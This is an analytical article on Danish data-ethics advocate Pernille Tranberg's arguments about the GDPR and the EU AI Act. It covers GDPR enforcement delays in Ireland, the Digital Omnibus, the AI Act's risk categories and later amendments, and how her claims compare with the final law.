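# Pernille Tranberg on the GDPR and the EU AI Act

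## Who Pernille Tranberg is and which laws are at issue

Pernille Tranberg is a Danish former journalist who now writes, lectures and advises on data ethics. She co-founded DataEthics.eu, a Danish non-profit that promotes responsible use of personal data. Tranberg argues that binding European rules on data and artificial intelligence (AI) protect people and can help European companies compete. Her argument mainly concerns two laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The GDPR has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

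### From reporter to adviser

Tranberg came to the subject through consumer and technology journalism. According to the founders' page of DataEthics.eu, she was a technology and investigative reporter at the national daily Politiken from 1996 to 2005 and editor-in-chief of the consumer magazine Tænk from 2005 to 2009. She then headed editorial development at the newspaper group Berlingske Media until 2013. After a fellowship at a Danish university, she was a special consultant at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, in 2014 and 2015. She worked there on "sustainable big data", according to Internet Policy Review's *Pernille Tranberg*, a contributor profile from that time.

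The focus of her books also shifted from individuals to rules. *Fake It* (2012), written with Steffan Heuer, taught what Tranberg calls digital self-defence, the steps people can take to protect their own data. *Data Ethics* (2016), written with Gry Hasselbalch, turned to companies and lawmakers. A 2021 book took up "data democracy", her term for a society in which people control the data about themselves. In *Expert of the month*, an interview with Boye (2020), she contrasted data democracy with the data dictatorship of some states and the data monopoly of the large technology companies.

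The Danish business ministry appointed Tranberg to its expert group on big tech for 2022 to 2024, and she writes two columns a month for Politiken, according to *Pernille Tranberg*, a conference biography from PublicSpaces.

Tranberg also earns money from data ethics. Boye & Company's speaker profile, *Pernille Tranberg (DK)*, describes her as an adviser who carries out data-ethics reviews for companies, organisations and public institutions, and Digital Insurance's *Pernille Tranberg* links her to a data-ethics consultancy. She therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that data ethics pays, because companies that believe it are more likely to buy a review or a lecture. Stricter laws can also bring her customers, since companies with new duties tend to buy advice. This doesn't make her claims false, but her own examples of companies that gained from good conduct are weak evidence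 unless someone without a stake has found the same.

### DataEthics.eu and its bylines

DataEthics.eu calls itself a "thinkdotank", a think tank that also wants to act. Tranberg, Hasselbalch and the lawyer Birgitte Kofod Olsen set it up in August 2015, while Tranberg and Hasselbalch were writing their book. According to its *About* page, DataEthics.eu is a voluntary association with a limited budget, and its team works unpaid apart from small fees on funded projects. It refuses sponsorship from companies it considers unethical with data, and counts Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft among them. It has taken foundation money from Luminate, part of the Omidyar Group, which paid in 2019 for a white paper on how public bodies can buy AI ethically. It also collects a small administration fee from a closed network of companies that exchange good practice.

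Tranberg's and Hasselbalch's different careers matter when someone credits DataEthics.eu with influence on EU law. Hasselbalch, a scholar with a PhD in data ethics, sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and contributed to its ethics guidelines for Trustworthy AI, according to the European Commission's *Gry Hasselbalch* profile. Tranberg was not a member and comments on the resulting law from outside.

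The texts on the organisation's website need the same care, because several people write there and some pages name no author. The most useful text on the AI Act is DataEthics.eu's *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The site's data lists Tranberg as the author, and the article argues for a position, so it is good evidence of what she thinks. DataEthics.eu's *What is Data Ethics?* (2020) reads like a statement for the whole organisation, but it is credited to Hasselbalch.

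DataEthics.eu's *Public Lecture* (2025), a notice for an event in Aarhus, lists Tranberg as its author but introduces her in the third person as one of the speakers, so she may only have posted it. No personal name appears on the organisation's principles or its list of frequently asked questions. They are evidence of a position that Tranberg helps to promote as communications director, but not of her own wording or her view on every point.

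### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers "personal data", meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name on a customer list, or a trail of locations from a phone if someone could trace it to the phone's owner. The regulation applies to companies and public authorities in the EU. It also applies to companies elsewhere, such as American platforms, if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, even if their servers are outside the EU.

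Whoever uses personal data needs a legal basis. Article 6 offers six:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's life
- a public task
- a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh

Consent is thus only one route, though cookie pop-ups have made it the most visible one.

Even with a legal basis, a company faces limits on what data it may collect and how it may use that data. Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for a specific, stated purpose and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Under data minimisation, it may collect only what the purpose needs. An online shop that asks for an address to deliver a parcel has a contract as its legal basis. It has no evident need for the customer's date of birth, and the sale doesn't entitle it to pass the address to a political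 campaign. The shop must also delete the data once it no longer needs it.

Under the GDPR, people have the right to get a copy of their data from whoever holds it, have errors corrected, object to certain uses and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. They can also take some of their data to another service, a right called portability. Article 22 also protects them, with exceptions, from decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

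National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. For the most serious breaches, they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €4 billion. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is still €20 million, although the authority must keep any fine proportionate.

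### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The AI Act focuses more on how a system is used than on the data in it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk.

The AI Act's highest risk category is banned practices. The Commission lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

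High-risk AI is lawful but carries the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because the law lists its use. The list includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers must manage the risks, document how the system works and design it so that a human can oversee it. In her 2023 article on DataEthics.eu, Tranberg calls high-risk AI the "most difficult and largest category" and regrets that developers themselves must judge whether their systems belong in it.

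Some AI systems are subject to transparency rules. Providers must make sure that chatbot users know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A system can also fall under the high-risk rules at the same time, as a chatbot that screens job applicants would. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act sets no specific duties for them.

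Models such as OpenAI's GPT fit badly into this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses. Tranberg calls them foundation models; the final law calls them "general-purpose AI models" and covers them in a separate chapter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for these models depend on their capabilities, not on a particular use.

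The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR, and a single product can fall under both. Under the GDPR, an employer that ranks job applicants with AI needs a legal basis for using their personal data and must answer their requests to see that data. Under the AI Act, the ranking software is high-risk AI, and both the company that built it and the employer that uses it have duties.

### The two laws from 2016 to 2026

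The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and four years of heavily lobbied negotiation followed. The main steps since then are these.

| Date | Law | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | GDPR | The EU adopts the regulation |
| May 2018 | GDPR | The rules begin to apply |
| April 2021 | AI Act | The Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | AI Act | Parliament and member states reach agreement |
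| August 2024 | AI Act | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | AI Act | The first eight bans apply |
| August 2025 | AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | Both | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, and the AI Omnibus |
| July 2026 | AI Act | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2026 | AI Act | Most remaining rules apply, but not those for high-risk AI |
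| October 2026 | GDPR | Member states agree their position on the Digital Omnibus |
| December 2026 | AI Act | The ninth ban applies |

The GDPR has applied for more than eight years, and its text has not yet changed. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed only on their negotiating position for changing it, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The AI Act has already been amended, before taking full effect. Its rules for the listed high-risk uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. Tranberg's claims about the GDPR can therefore be checked against its results, but much of what she expects from the AI Act can't be checked yet.

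### Data ethics and legal compliance

Tranberg uses "data ethics" to mean good conduct with data that goes beyond what the law requires. In their 2016 book, Hasselbalch and Tranberg describe ethical companies as those that comply with data protection law and also follow its spirit. As a test, they ask whether the people who run the company would accept a practice as consumers, or want their children to grow up with it.

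DataEthics.eu's *Data Ethics Principles* state the idea more formally. They treat the GDPR and European human rights law as a minimum and call data ethics "the step further". The principles put human interests before commercial and institutional ones, and say people should control their data and be able to understand what happens to it. Organisations should be accountable for their own data processing and that of their subcontractors, and should take special care with people whom profiling could harm. A questionnaire applies the principles to practical questions, such as whether a service can process data on the user's device or whether an outsider can audit it.

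DataEthics.eu's *FAQ* illustrates the gap between legal and ethical with cookies that let outside companies follow visitors across websites. A public authority may have valid consent for them through a pop-up, but DataEthics.eu still considers it unethical to share data about citizens' behaviour in this way, because few people understand what they have agreed to. Another example is deleting sensitive data earlier than the law requires. Both examples extend a concern already present in the GDPR.

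The organisation considers it unethical to store data with a company from a country that allows "data monopolies", even where the law permits it, and approves of cloud providers based in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Since Tranberg calls the big technology companies monopolies, this comes close to a rule against American cloud services. The position is as much about economic power as about privacy, and someone could accept the rest of the principles without it. It is also not always consistent, because in the same list of questions the organisation cites Apple as a model for processing data on the device, although it would refuse Apple's sponsorship.

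A more basic criticism is that talk of ethics lets companies and governments look responsible while weakening or delaying law. Hasselbalch (2019), in *Making sense of data ethics*, reports this charge of "ethics washing" and concedes that data ethics has no shared definition. She argues that data ethics initiatives complement the GDPR and cannot replace it. Tranberg's version partly meets the objection by treating legal compliance as the minimum, but it does not settle who checks whether a company does more than the law requires. A company can fill in the questionnaire itself and call the result ethical, and the organisation admits in its own advice that few credible certification schemes exist.

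The law can also come to require what was once an ethical choice. In her 2023 article, Tranberg gives the example of a computer-generated news presenter. Telling viewers that the presenter is artificial was a matter of ethics at the time, but the AI Act would make it a legal requirement. This creates a difficulty for the commercial side of her argument. A company can stand out by voluntarily doing what its rivals do not, but this advantage disappears once the law requires it of all of them. If regulation is to favour European companies, the advantage has to come from something else, such as earlier preparation or customers who insist on proof of compliance.

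Tranberg argues that binding European rules on data and AI protect people from uses of technology they cannot see or control, provided that governments enforce the rules, as she urges in her conference slides. She also thinks the rules can give European companies a commercial advantage if the companies earn trust by doing more than the law requires and public bodies buy from those that act legally and ethically.

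## The GDPR as a model and the problem of enforcement

Tranberg supports the GDPR because it gives people some control over their data and limits companies that have built up data monopolies, while still allowing data to be shared. The programme of BornHack, a Danish hacker camp, lists a session with her on 25 August 2017, nine months before the rules began to apply. It describes the GDPR as a constraint on "Big Data monopolies" and as an opportunity for private companies and public bodies to share data. The description uses "we" and names no writer, so it is better evidence of what she came to discuss than of what she had concluded, and her own articles go further than it does.

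### Control, monopolies and sharing

The argument about monopolies comes from openDemocracy's 2016 article *The free space for data monopolies in Europe is shrinking*, which the Green European Journal lists under Tranberg's name. Its example is Nettby, a Norwegian social network with over 800,000 users and nine employees, which closed in 2010 after its users left for other networks. According to the article, the GDPR could control data monopolies if authorities enforce it equally against European and foreign companies, and if antitrust and consumer law back it up. The GDPR can stop a company from freely reusing one service's data in another, but it can't bring back users who followed their friends to another network.

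*In a Data Democracy Individuals Control Their Own Data* (Tranberg, 2019) describes how individual control might work. Each person would have a "personal data store", similar to a bank for data, and would set rules for who may see what. A doctor might always have access to health data, and an online supermarket might know that a customer is vegetarian. A service without permission would have to ask for it, and permissions could expire. The DataEthics.eu article adds that companies would benefit too, because people who gain from sharing their data have a reason to keep it accurate.

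In *New Book*, a chapter from her 2021 book on data democracy, Tranberg calls the GDPR Europe's first step in this direction. She points to the right to portability, which people could use to fill a data store of their choice. She prefers "control" to "ownership" because she thinks nobody can own personal data, not even the person it describes. However, a company that analyses anonymised data with people's approval would own the insights it gains.

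The GDPR provides much less control than this. A tax office or an employer can often use personal data without asking, because the law does not always require consent. Portability covers only data that people have provided, and only where a company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. A customer can take a playlist to another music service, but has no right to take the profile of musical taste that the first service inferred from it. Tranberg concedes part of this in the 2019 article, where she doubts that the Danish state will ever give up control of citizens' data and settles for the right to a copy. "First step" is therefore a fair description of the law, but her data democracy would also need new services and technical standards that the GDPR does not provide.

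### How a cross-border complaint travels

People can use these rights against a large platform only if an authority acts on their complaints. When a company operates in several EU countries, a complaint usually goes through these steps:

1. A person, or an organisation acting for them, complains to a national authority, usually the one where the person lives.
2. That authority passes the case to the lead authority, in the country where the company has its main EU office.
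3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
4. The other authorities have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, settles the dispute with a binding vote.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision and any fine.
6. The company can challenge the decision in court.

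Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for most large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Meyer (2019), in *Europe’s privacy laws are tough*, traced this to the country's low corporate taxes and called Ireland an almost accidental battlefield for privacy. Cases stall mainly during the investigation, for which the GDPR sets no deadline, but also in the courts.

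A complaint against LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, shows both delays. In May 2018, days after the GDPR began to apply, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained to the French authority, CNIL, which passed the case to Ireland. The Irish authority sent its draft decision to the other authorities in July 2024. None objected, and in October 2024 the Irish authority fined LinkedIn €310 million. It found that users' consent to targeted advertising based on data from third parties was not freely given, sufficiently informed, specific or unambiguous. The case took more than six years even though no dispute went before the Board. LinkedIn appealed, so it had still not paid by February 2026.

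La Quadrature du Net also complained about Google in May 2018, and CNIL fined the company €50 million the following January, the quickest large fine of the GDPR's early years. The case bypassed the procedure above because CNIL found that Google's Irish office did not yet take the relevant decisions. Google therefore had no lead authority in the EU, and CNIL could act alone.

### What Tranberg says about enforcement

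DataEthics.eu complained about the delays early on. *GDPR Still More Words Than Action* (2020), a short post of 2 January credited only to the organisation, draws on reporting by Politico. It describes CNIL's fine as the only enforcement until then. The post lists the pending complaints, several of them from noyb, the Austrian campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems. Noyb accused Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, among others, of forcing users to hand over data in return for access. The post also says that six of La Quadrature du Net's seven complaints against big technology companies were "in limbo". One of the six was the LinkedIn complaint, which remained unresolved for almost five more years.

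The claim that there had been no other enforcement was too sweeping. In October 2019, for example, the Berlin authority had fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million. But the criticism was accurate for the largest platforms, which the complainants focused on most.

Tranberg makes a milder version of the complaint in DataEthics.eu's *A Data Democracy is A Shared Responsibility* (2021). She writes that Europe needs updated laws and must enforce them, and that some EU countries have lagged behind. She also calls regulation "far from enough". Her example is the EU's record 2018 fine against Google, which the company was still fighting three years later. The case shows that a rich company can delay payment for years under either antitrust or data protection law. It isn't evidence that national data protection authorities are slow, because it was an antitrust case that the European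 Commission handled itself.

Because the law is slow, Tranberg also wants public bodies to buy from ethical suppliers and individuals to choose alternatives to Google's services. She argues that Apple did more than American regulators to improve Facebook's conduct, because Facebook needed a place in Apple's app store. This argument is in tension with her concern about monopolies, since Apple could put pressure on Facebook only because it controlled access to so many users.

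Tranberg makes her strongest charge in her 2023 article on DataEthics.eu, where she writes that the American giants often launch services they know to be unlawful and unethical, then apologise if problems arise. She says Mark Zuckerberg, for example, pretended before the US Senate to be surprised that Facebook's algorithm manipulated users. She also says OpenAI's Sam Altman launched ChatGPT knowing that its developers had used people's data and artwork from across the web without permission.

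Tranberg cites no finding under the GDPR for either example. The charge also combines two claims that need different evidence, that companies launch first and deal with the law later and that they know they are breaking it. Authorities have repeatedly found that large platforms, including LinkedIn, used data unlawfully for years, which supports the first claim. Companies do sometimes wait, however. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish authority asked for more information about its effects on privacy. The second claim is much harder to prove, and companies often argue that the rules were unclear. The charge is plausible as a description of incentives, because a company that expects a decision in six years and a long appeal can earn money from a disputed practice in the meantime.

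### The Irish record

By February 2026, the Irish authority had imposed more than €4 billion in fines, but the state had collected less than €20 million, or under 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*. Companies had gone to court over 13 of the 15 decisions. The table gives a selection from the newspaper's account.

| Company | Year | Fine | Subject | Status in February 2026 |
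|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2022 | €17 million | Poor records of security measures | Paid |
| Instagram (Meta) | 2022 | €405 million | Teenagers' contact details made public | Under appeal |
| Meta | 2023 | €1.2 billion | Transfers of data to the US | Under appeal |
| TikTok | 2023 | €345 million | Children's privacy | Under appeal |
| LinkedIn | 2024 | €310 million | Consent for targeted advertising | Under appeal |
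| TikTok | 2025 | €530 million | Transfers of data to China | Under appeal |

The only other fine a company had accepted was €450,000 for Twitter, now X. Companies contested every fine above €17 million and two smaller ones, €11 million for Meta and €5.5 million for WhatsApp. The collection rate is still a poor measure of the Irish authority's performance, because the authority can't collect a fine until the appeals end. The time it takes to reach a decision is a better measure.

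The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, examined that question in *Irish Big Tech enforcement in 2023* (2024). It found that more than half of the authority's decisions against big technology companies that had broken the GDPR took over four years, and that in 2023 other European authorities had overruled Ireland and ordered stronger action against WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. The ICCL is not neutral, since Johnny Ryan, who runs its enforcement unit, had earlier brought one of the complaints against Google that DataEthics.eu listed in 2020. But its figures come from the cases in the authority's own annual report.

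The €1.2 billion fine against Meta is the clearest example of such a dispute. The Irish authority proposed ordering Meta to suspend its transfers of data to the United States, but argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate. Other authorities objected, and the Board told Ireland to impose one. Ireland's argument has some force, since an order that stops an unlawful practice may protect people better than a fine the company can contest for years. It does not explain the long investigations, which the authority usually defends by saying that the cases are complex and its decisions must survive in court.

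EDRi's *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU’s fightback* (2025), an article from a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the authority more harshly. As of 2021, the authority had decided only four of the 196 cases in which it claimed the leading role. It also closed many complaints through "amicable" settlements, often accepting a company's assurance that the problem no longer existed. When the Board told the authority to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, the authority sued, arguing that this exceeded the Board's powers. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025. The count of four cases is now out of date, because most of the authority's large fines date from 2022 or later. The settlements are a more lasting concern, because they can leave a company's general practice unchanged.

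Fines are rare across the EU, not just in Ireland. Only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities end in one, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day*. The other cases are not all failures of enforcement, since some complaints are unfounded and an authority can order a company to change its conduct without fining it. Noyb also calculates that its own litigation led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. If so, large fines depend heavily on a small group with the money and expertise to pursue complaints for years, whereas Tranberg describes ordinary citizens as being in control.

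A regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025 may shorten the investigations in cross-border cases. From April 2027, the lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Under these limits, the LinkedIn draft, which came in July 2024, would have been due by around the end of 2020. The regulation does not speed up court proceedings.

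### What the Digital Omnibus would change

While authorities are getting deadlines for enforcing the GDPR, EU lawmakers are negotiating over its content. The Digital Omnibus would loosen several of its rules. Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critical analysis from a Berlin think tank, sets out the main changes:

- **Personal data.** Pseudonymised data, in which codes or aliases replace names, would no longer count as personal data for a holder who is not reasonably likely to identify the people behind it. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and kept the key, a company that received the records could fall outside the GDPR.
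- **AI.** Companies could process sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in AI systems incidentally.
- **Research.** The GDPR would define scientific research, which enjoys exemptions from many duties. Noyb fears that a broad definition would let companies present product development as research.
- **Access.** Organisations could refuse requests for a copy of personal data if people used them for purposes other than data protection.
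- **Cookies.** People could accept or refuse cookies with one click for six months, or set their preferences once for all websites.

The Commission presents the package as simplification and expects it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The Delors Centre objects that this estimate leaves out the costs of adapting to new rules, and that the Commission carried out no full impact assessment. It also argues that looser rules could strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate these markets. Riekeles and Ryan (2025), in *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, blame Europe's weakness on the EU's delay or failure in applying its laws, and expect a weaker GDPR to make matters worse.

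The member states have rejected the most far-reaching change. Their October negotiating position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The position would still make it easier to train AI on personal data. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister whose government chaired the talks, said the agreement maintained "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl (2026) concludes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, published by the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the position often makes data easier to use at the expense of data protection. As of December 2026, the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree on a final text of the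 Digital Omnibus.

Tranberg does not appear to have published a signed reaction to the proposal. Judged by her earlier arguments, it has good and bad parts. Letting people set their privacy preferences once, and requiring every website to respect them, would bring the law closer to the personal data store she described in 2019. Limiting access requests would weaken the right to a copy of one's data, which she treated as the minimum where full control is not possible.

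## The AI Act: support, criticism and later changes

Before the EU had a law on AI, it had voluntary guidelines. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members included Gry Hasselbalch, published ethics guidelines for Trustworthy AI. They set seven requirements for AI systems:

- human control over the system
- reliable operation and protection against attacks
- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
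- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of all groups of people
- benefit to society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the results

The AI Act later turned most of these into binding duties for high-risk AI. Providers must, for example, check the quality of their training data. The environmental requirement remains largely voluntary.

### How DataEthics.eu covered the guidelines

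Hasselbalch defended the guidelines she had helped to write. Critics had accused the expert group of ethics washing because it renamed the "red lines" in its draft "critical concerns". In *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, Hasselbalch (2019) replied that the concerns themselves, including mass scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons, had stayed in the text. She added that these issues needed regulation as well as guidelines. The AI Act has since banned social scoring, but it does not cover military systems.

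By February 2020 Hasselbalch was less satisfied. In DataEthics.eu's *EUs Digital, AI and Data Strategy lacks ambition on ethics* (2020), which she signed, she objected that the European Commission's new strategy treated trustworthiness mainly as a matter of risk and compliance. She wanted the EU to invest in research and in technical methods, such as better ways to anonymise data. She feared that developers would otherwise add ethics as an afterthought, as they had with privacy.

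In July 2020 the expert group turned the seven requirements into a voluntary questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2020), an unsigned post, describes it as a self-evaluation tool from which organisations can take the parts they need. The group had tested an earlier version through fifty interviews with companies and two public questionnaires.

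### The Copenhagen emergency-call system

Tranberg covered an attempt to apply the guidelines to a working system. *Paper* (2021), a DataEthics.eu post under her name, describes an assessment of software that helps emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise cardiac arrests. The software, made by the Danish company Corti, transcribes calls and predicts from the text whether someone's heart has stopped. Its developers trained it on recordings of calls from 2014, and dispatchers began using it in autumn 2020.

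Roberto Zicari, a professor at a Helsinki university, led an international team of doctors, lawyers, philosophers and technical experts. The team checked its members for conflicts of interest. It then worked through situations in which dispatchers might use the software, listed the problems in ordinary language and matched them to the seven requirements. Tranberg calls the team independent, but she describes the exercise as a self-assessment because doctors from the emergency service took part.

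The team found ten ethical issues. Two concern whether the software works. It detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did but also raised more false alarms, and it did not significantly improve the dispatchers' own ability to recognise them. Two others concern fairness, since the training data and the trials did not represent the full range of callers, including people with accents. Dispatchers could not see why the software had raised an alarm, and nobody had made clear whether they should treat it as advice or an instruction. The team also criticised the handling of callers' data, the protection against cyberattacks and the lack of a formal ethical review. It doubted that the Danish authorities had sufficiently checked the software's safety.

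Corti replied in December 2021, and DataEthics.eu added the reply to the post. The company said the software performed better in a live trial than on old recordings, and that nobody had properly tested whether dispatchers responded to its alerts. Corti also corrected technical errors in the assessment and objected to criticism of how the software handled calls in English, because it had designed the software only for Danish. That objection is reasonable, but it does little to address the concern about fairness, since people who speak little Danish also call for ambulances.

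Tranberg concludes in her post that independent experts should be able to assess such systems before anyone uses them. The AI Act only partly provides for this. Software that classifies emergency calls is on its high-risk list, but providers of this and most other listed systems check their own compliance. The law requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices.

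### The dispute over foundation models

Tranberg published her main article on the AI Act on DataEthics.eu on 19 December 2023, eleven days after negotiators had agreed on the law. She begins with Mistral, a French AI start-up with 22 employees, worth about €2 billion. President Emmanuel Macron, supported by Germany and Italy, wanted voluntary rules for foundation models, as in the United States and Britain, where Mistral had its main competitors. Tranberg writes that the Council, which represents all the member states, recommended the same. This overstates the support, because the Council's formal position of December 2022 had provided for binding requirements for general-purpose AI.

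Macron did not get his way. Under the final law, providers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. France still got some of what it wanted, since companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and openly released models are exempt from some duties.

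Tranberg explains Macron's resistance by national interest. She argues that politicians become less willing to regulate large or promising companies once their own country has them, and she sees the same pattern in the United States. The best evidence for this, which she uses for another purpose, is that France itself proposed rules for such models in May 2022, about a year before Mistral existed, and opposed them by late 2023. But ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime and raised the economic stakes for every government. National interest also explains Italy's position less well, since Italy had no company as prominent as Mistral.

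Tranberg also accuses the American technology companies of lobbying to weaken the law while publicly calling for regulation, and links to research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Her example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote that lawmakers had added foundation models at the last minute. She calls this "a little lie" and cites the French proposal of 2022 as evidence against it. She is right that the statement was false, but this does not show that LeCun knew it was. Her own account also shows that a European start-up, as well as the American companies, put pressure on lawmakers.

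Despite these criticisms, she praises the EU for replacing voluntary promises with binding rules. In her view, companies develop AI purely for profit, and the law is an attempt to put it under democratic control. "Purely" is too strong, since universities and public bodies develop AI too. Her point about democratic control is more persuasive, because an elected parliament and national governments approved the law. However, their representatives settled the disputed points in almost 40 hours of closed negotiations, in which well-connected companies had better access than ordinary citizens.

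### Tranberg's claims and the final law

Tranberg wrote before the final text was available, so some errors of detail were likely. Her least accurate claim is that, under the AI Act, Snapchat could not have launched its chatbot, which many children use, without proving that there was no risk of it manipulating them. A general chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, and its provider needs no approval before launch. The provider must tell users that they are talking to a machine, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. The AI Act also bans AI that causes serious harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age, but to enforce that ban, an authority would have to show that the chatbot broke it.

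Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to what Tranberg describes. It requires very large platforms, including Snapchat, to assess the risks of important new features before launch, but not to prove that there are no risks. Under the AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), these assessments are also the starting point for examining AI built into such platforms.

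Tranberg describes the AI Act's ban on predictive policing at one point as covering "certain applications" and at another as stopping police from predicting whether someone will become a criminal. Only the first, narrower description fits the law. Police may not rate someone as a likely offender solely on the basis of a profile or personality traits, such as where the person lives or how much debt they have. They may still use software that helps them assess a suspect from facts linked to a crime, or that predicts where burglaries will happen. The ban does not bind Danish police, because Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on policing.

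Her warning about loopholes in the bans has proved more accurate. She quotes AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, which expected the law to permit emotion recognition on asylum seekers and live face recognition to find crime suspects. The final text permits both. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, and its use at the border is classed as high-risk. Police may use live face recognition to look for suspects in certain serious crimes if national law allows it and, except in urgent cases, a court or independent authority has approved it first.

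Tranberg suggests that the same loophole could allow the face recognition at Brøndby Stadium near Copenhagen, where cameras compare spectators at the entrance with a list of banned football hooligans. According to her article, the Danish data protection authority allowed the system partly because it immediately deletes the images of everyone else. The stadium does not need the loophole, because the AI Act's ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement, and a football club that enforces its own entry bans is normally outside it. The system would probably count as high-risk AI, but the club's permission comes from data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place.

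Her complaint that developers classify their own systems is largely accurate, although the law sets the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption could cover software that converts CVs into a uniform format, but not software that profiles the applicants, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

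Providers that use this exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. An authority can demand to see the assessment and overrule it. In 2025 the Commission wanted to abolish the registration, but lawmakers kept it, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. They shortened the entry, which no longer has to summarise why the provider considers the system exempt, so outsiders will find it harder to spot the doubtful classifications that worry Tranberg.

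Tranberg overstates one of the other safeguards when she writes that all high-risk AI needs an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not normally have to carry out an assessment. She is right that people affected by high-risk AI can complain to an authority and, in many cases, demand an explanation of a decision.

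### Who enforces the AI Act

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever amount is higher. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline.

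Denmark's parliament passed the necessary law in time, on 8 May 2025, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, a summary on the site ai-regulation.com. Olsen (2025), then digital minister, named three supervisors in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, her speech introducing the bill: the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the body that administers the courts.

The AI Omnibus gives the AI Office more power. The office alone now supervises AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, including border control and banking. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It can inspect company premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. Companies that do not cooperate can face additional daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. When a national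 authority asks the office to examine a case, the office has four months to say whether it will act.

For the largest technology companies, this avoids the dependence on Ireland that slowed many GDPR cases. But a shortage of staff or political will in one office could then hold up the most important cases. The European Parliament and Council of the EU call on the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts, but do not set a number. Companies can still challenge its decisions in court.

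### The AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus is now law. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after talks had nearly collapsed in late April. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

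| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
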